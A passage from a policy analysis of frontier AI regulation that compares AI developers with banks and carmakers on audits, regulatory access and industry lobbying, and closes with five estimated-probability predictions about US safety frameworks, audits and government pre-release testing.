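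There are also very few frontier developers, so they can agree on a common scheme more easily than hundreds of chemical companies could, and they have a similar reason to. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that a serious accident at one developer would damage the reputation of them all. But auditors who depend on four or five large clients may hesitate to fail one of them.

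Regulators depend on developers for access, as bank supervisors did in 1994. Most outside evaluators see only what an ordinary customer sees, according to Brundage and colleagues, and those who see more rely on the company's goodwill and sometimes on its money. Officials do have some capacity of their own, since British and American government institutes have found problems in unreleased models that developers then fixed. The Federal Reserve escaped a similar dependence partly because it could collect detailed data from every large bank. A legal right to access may therefore matter as much as hiring more experts.

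Finally, AI developers disagree in public, whereas banks and carmakers mostly spoke through associations when they fought their rules. AI developers and their trade groups split over Illinois's audits and over whether to sign the EU Code. A legislator who hears from one developer that a requirement is impossible can ask another that already meets it. This should make it harder for the industry to block a rule and give the developers who support the rule more influence over its content.

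### Five predictions

The percentages below are rough estimates. They allow for the small number of cases and for the speed at which AI policy is changing.

*Frameworks will outlast their thresholds.* On 31 December 2029, large developers in the United States will still have a legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework, under state laws or a federal replacement. By then, at least three of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI will have changed a danger threshold or a required safeguard that was in their framework at the end of 2026. Developers revise their frameworks often, so the prediction depends mainly on whether the duty survives. It would probably survive if federal law replaced the state laws, because the House draft of June 2026 would put existing programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).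 There is about an 80 percent chance that both parts come true.

*If Congress overrides state laws on frontier AI by the end of 2028, there is about a 70 percent chance that the same statute will require outside audits or tests.* The House draft already offers this exchange. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year while freezing state laws on AI development. An override that relied on companies' own assessments would refute the prediction. The prediction may well go untested, because Congress may not pass an override at all. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that technology companies had lost their fight for one in the Senate.

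*A serious accident would probably lead to tests that the government controls.* A serious accident here means an incident by the end of 2028 that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage, and that American officials publicly attribute to a frontier model. If one happens, there is about a 75 percent chance that within two years federal law will require developers to put new models through pre-release tests that the government runs or specifies. The prediction fails if developers still choose all their own tests after two years. Congress might also act without an accident, as it did on automatic braking. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government stop a release.

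*Illinois's audits will start late or in a weaker form.* By 31 December 2028, an amendment, an official interpretation or a court order will have delayed the audit duty or narrowed what auditors may examine. The prediction is wrong if developers have to comply on time with the duty as passed. A federal override would leave it neither right nor wrong. The odds are only about even, because the audits check whether a company follows its own framework, whereas the industries that fought hardest after losing the dispute over what the rules would say faced expensive numerical tests. Two of the companies most affected also supported the law.

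*Audits alone will not drive any large developer out.* Through the end of 2029, no developer covered by California's heavier duties will cite the cost of frameworks, reports or audits as a main reason for leaving frontier development. One such statement would refute this prediction. It has about a 95 percent chance of holding, since these duties are cheap compared with training a model. If it holds, OpenAI and Anthropic will have gained little over their large rivals by testing early. A compulsory wait before release could give early testers a larger advantage, because a few weeks' delay may cost a developer far more than an auditor's fee, and a company that already builds outside testing into its schedule would lose less time.
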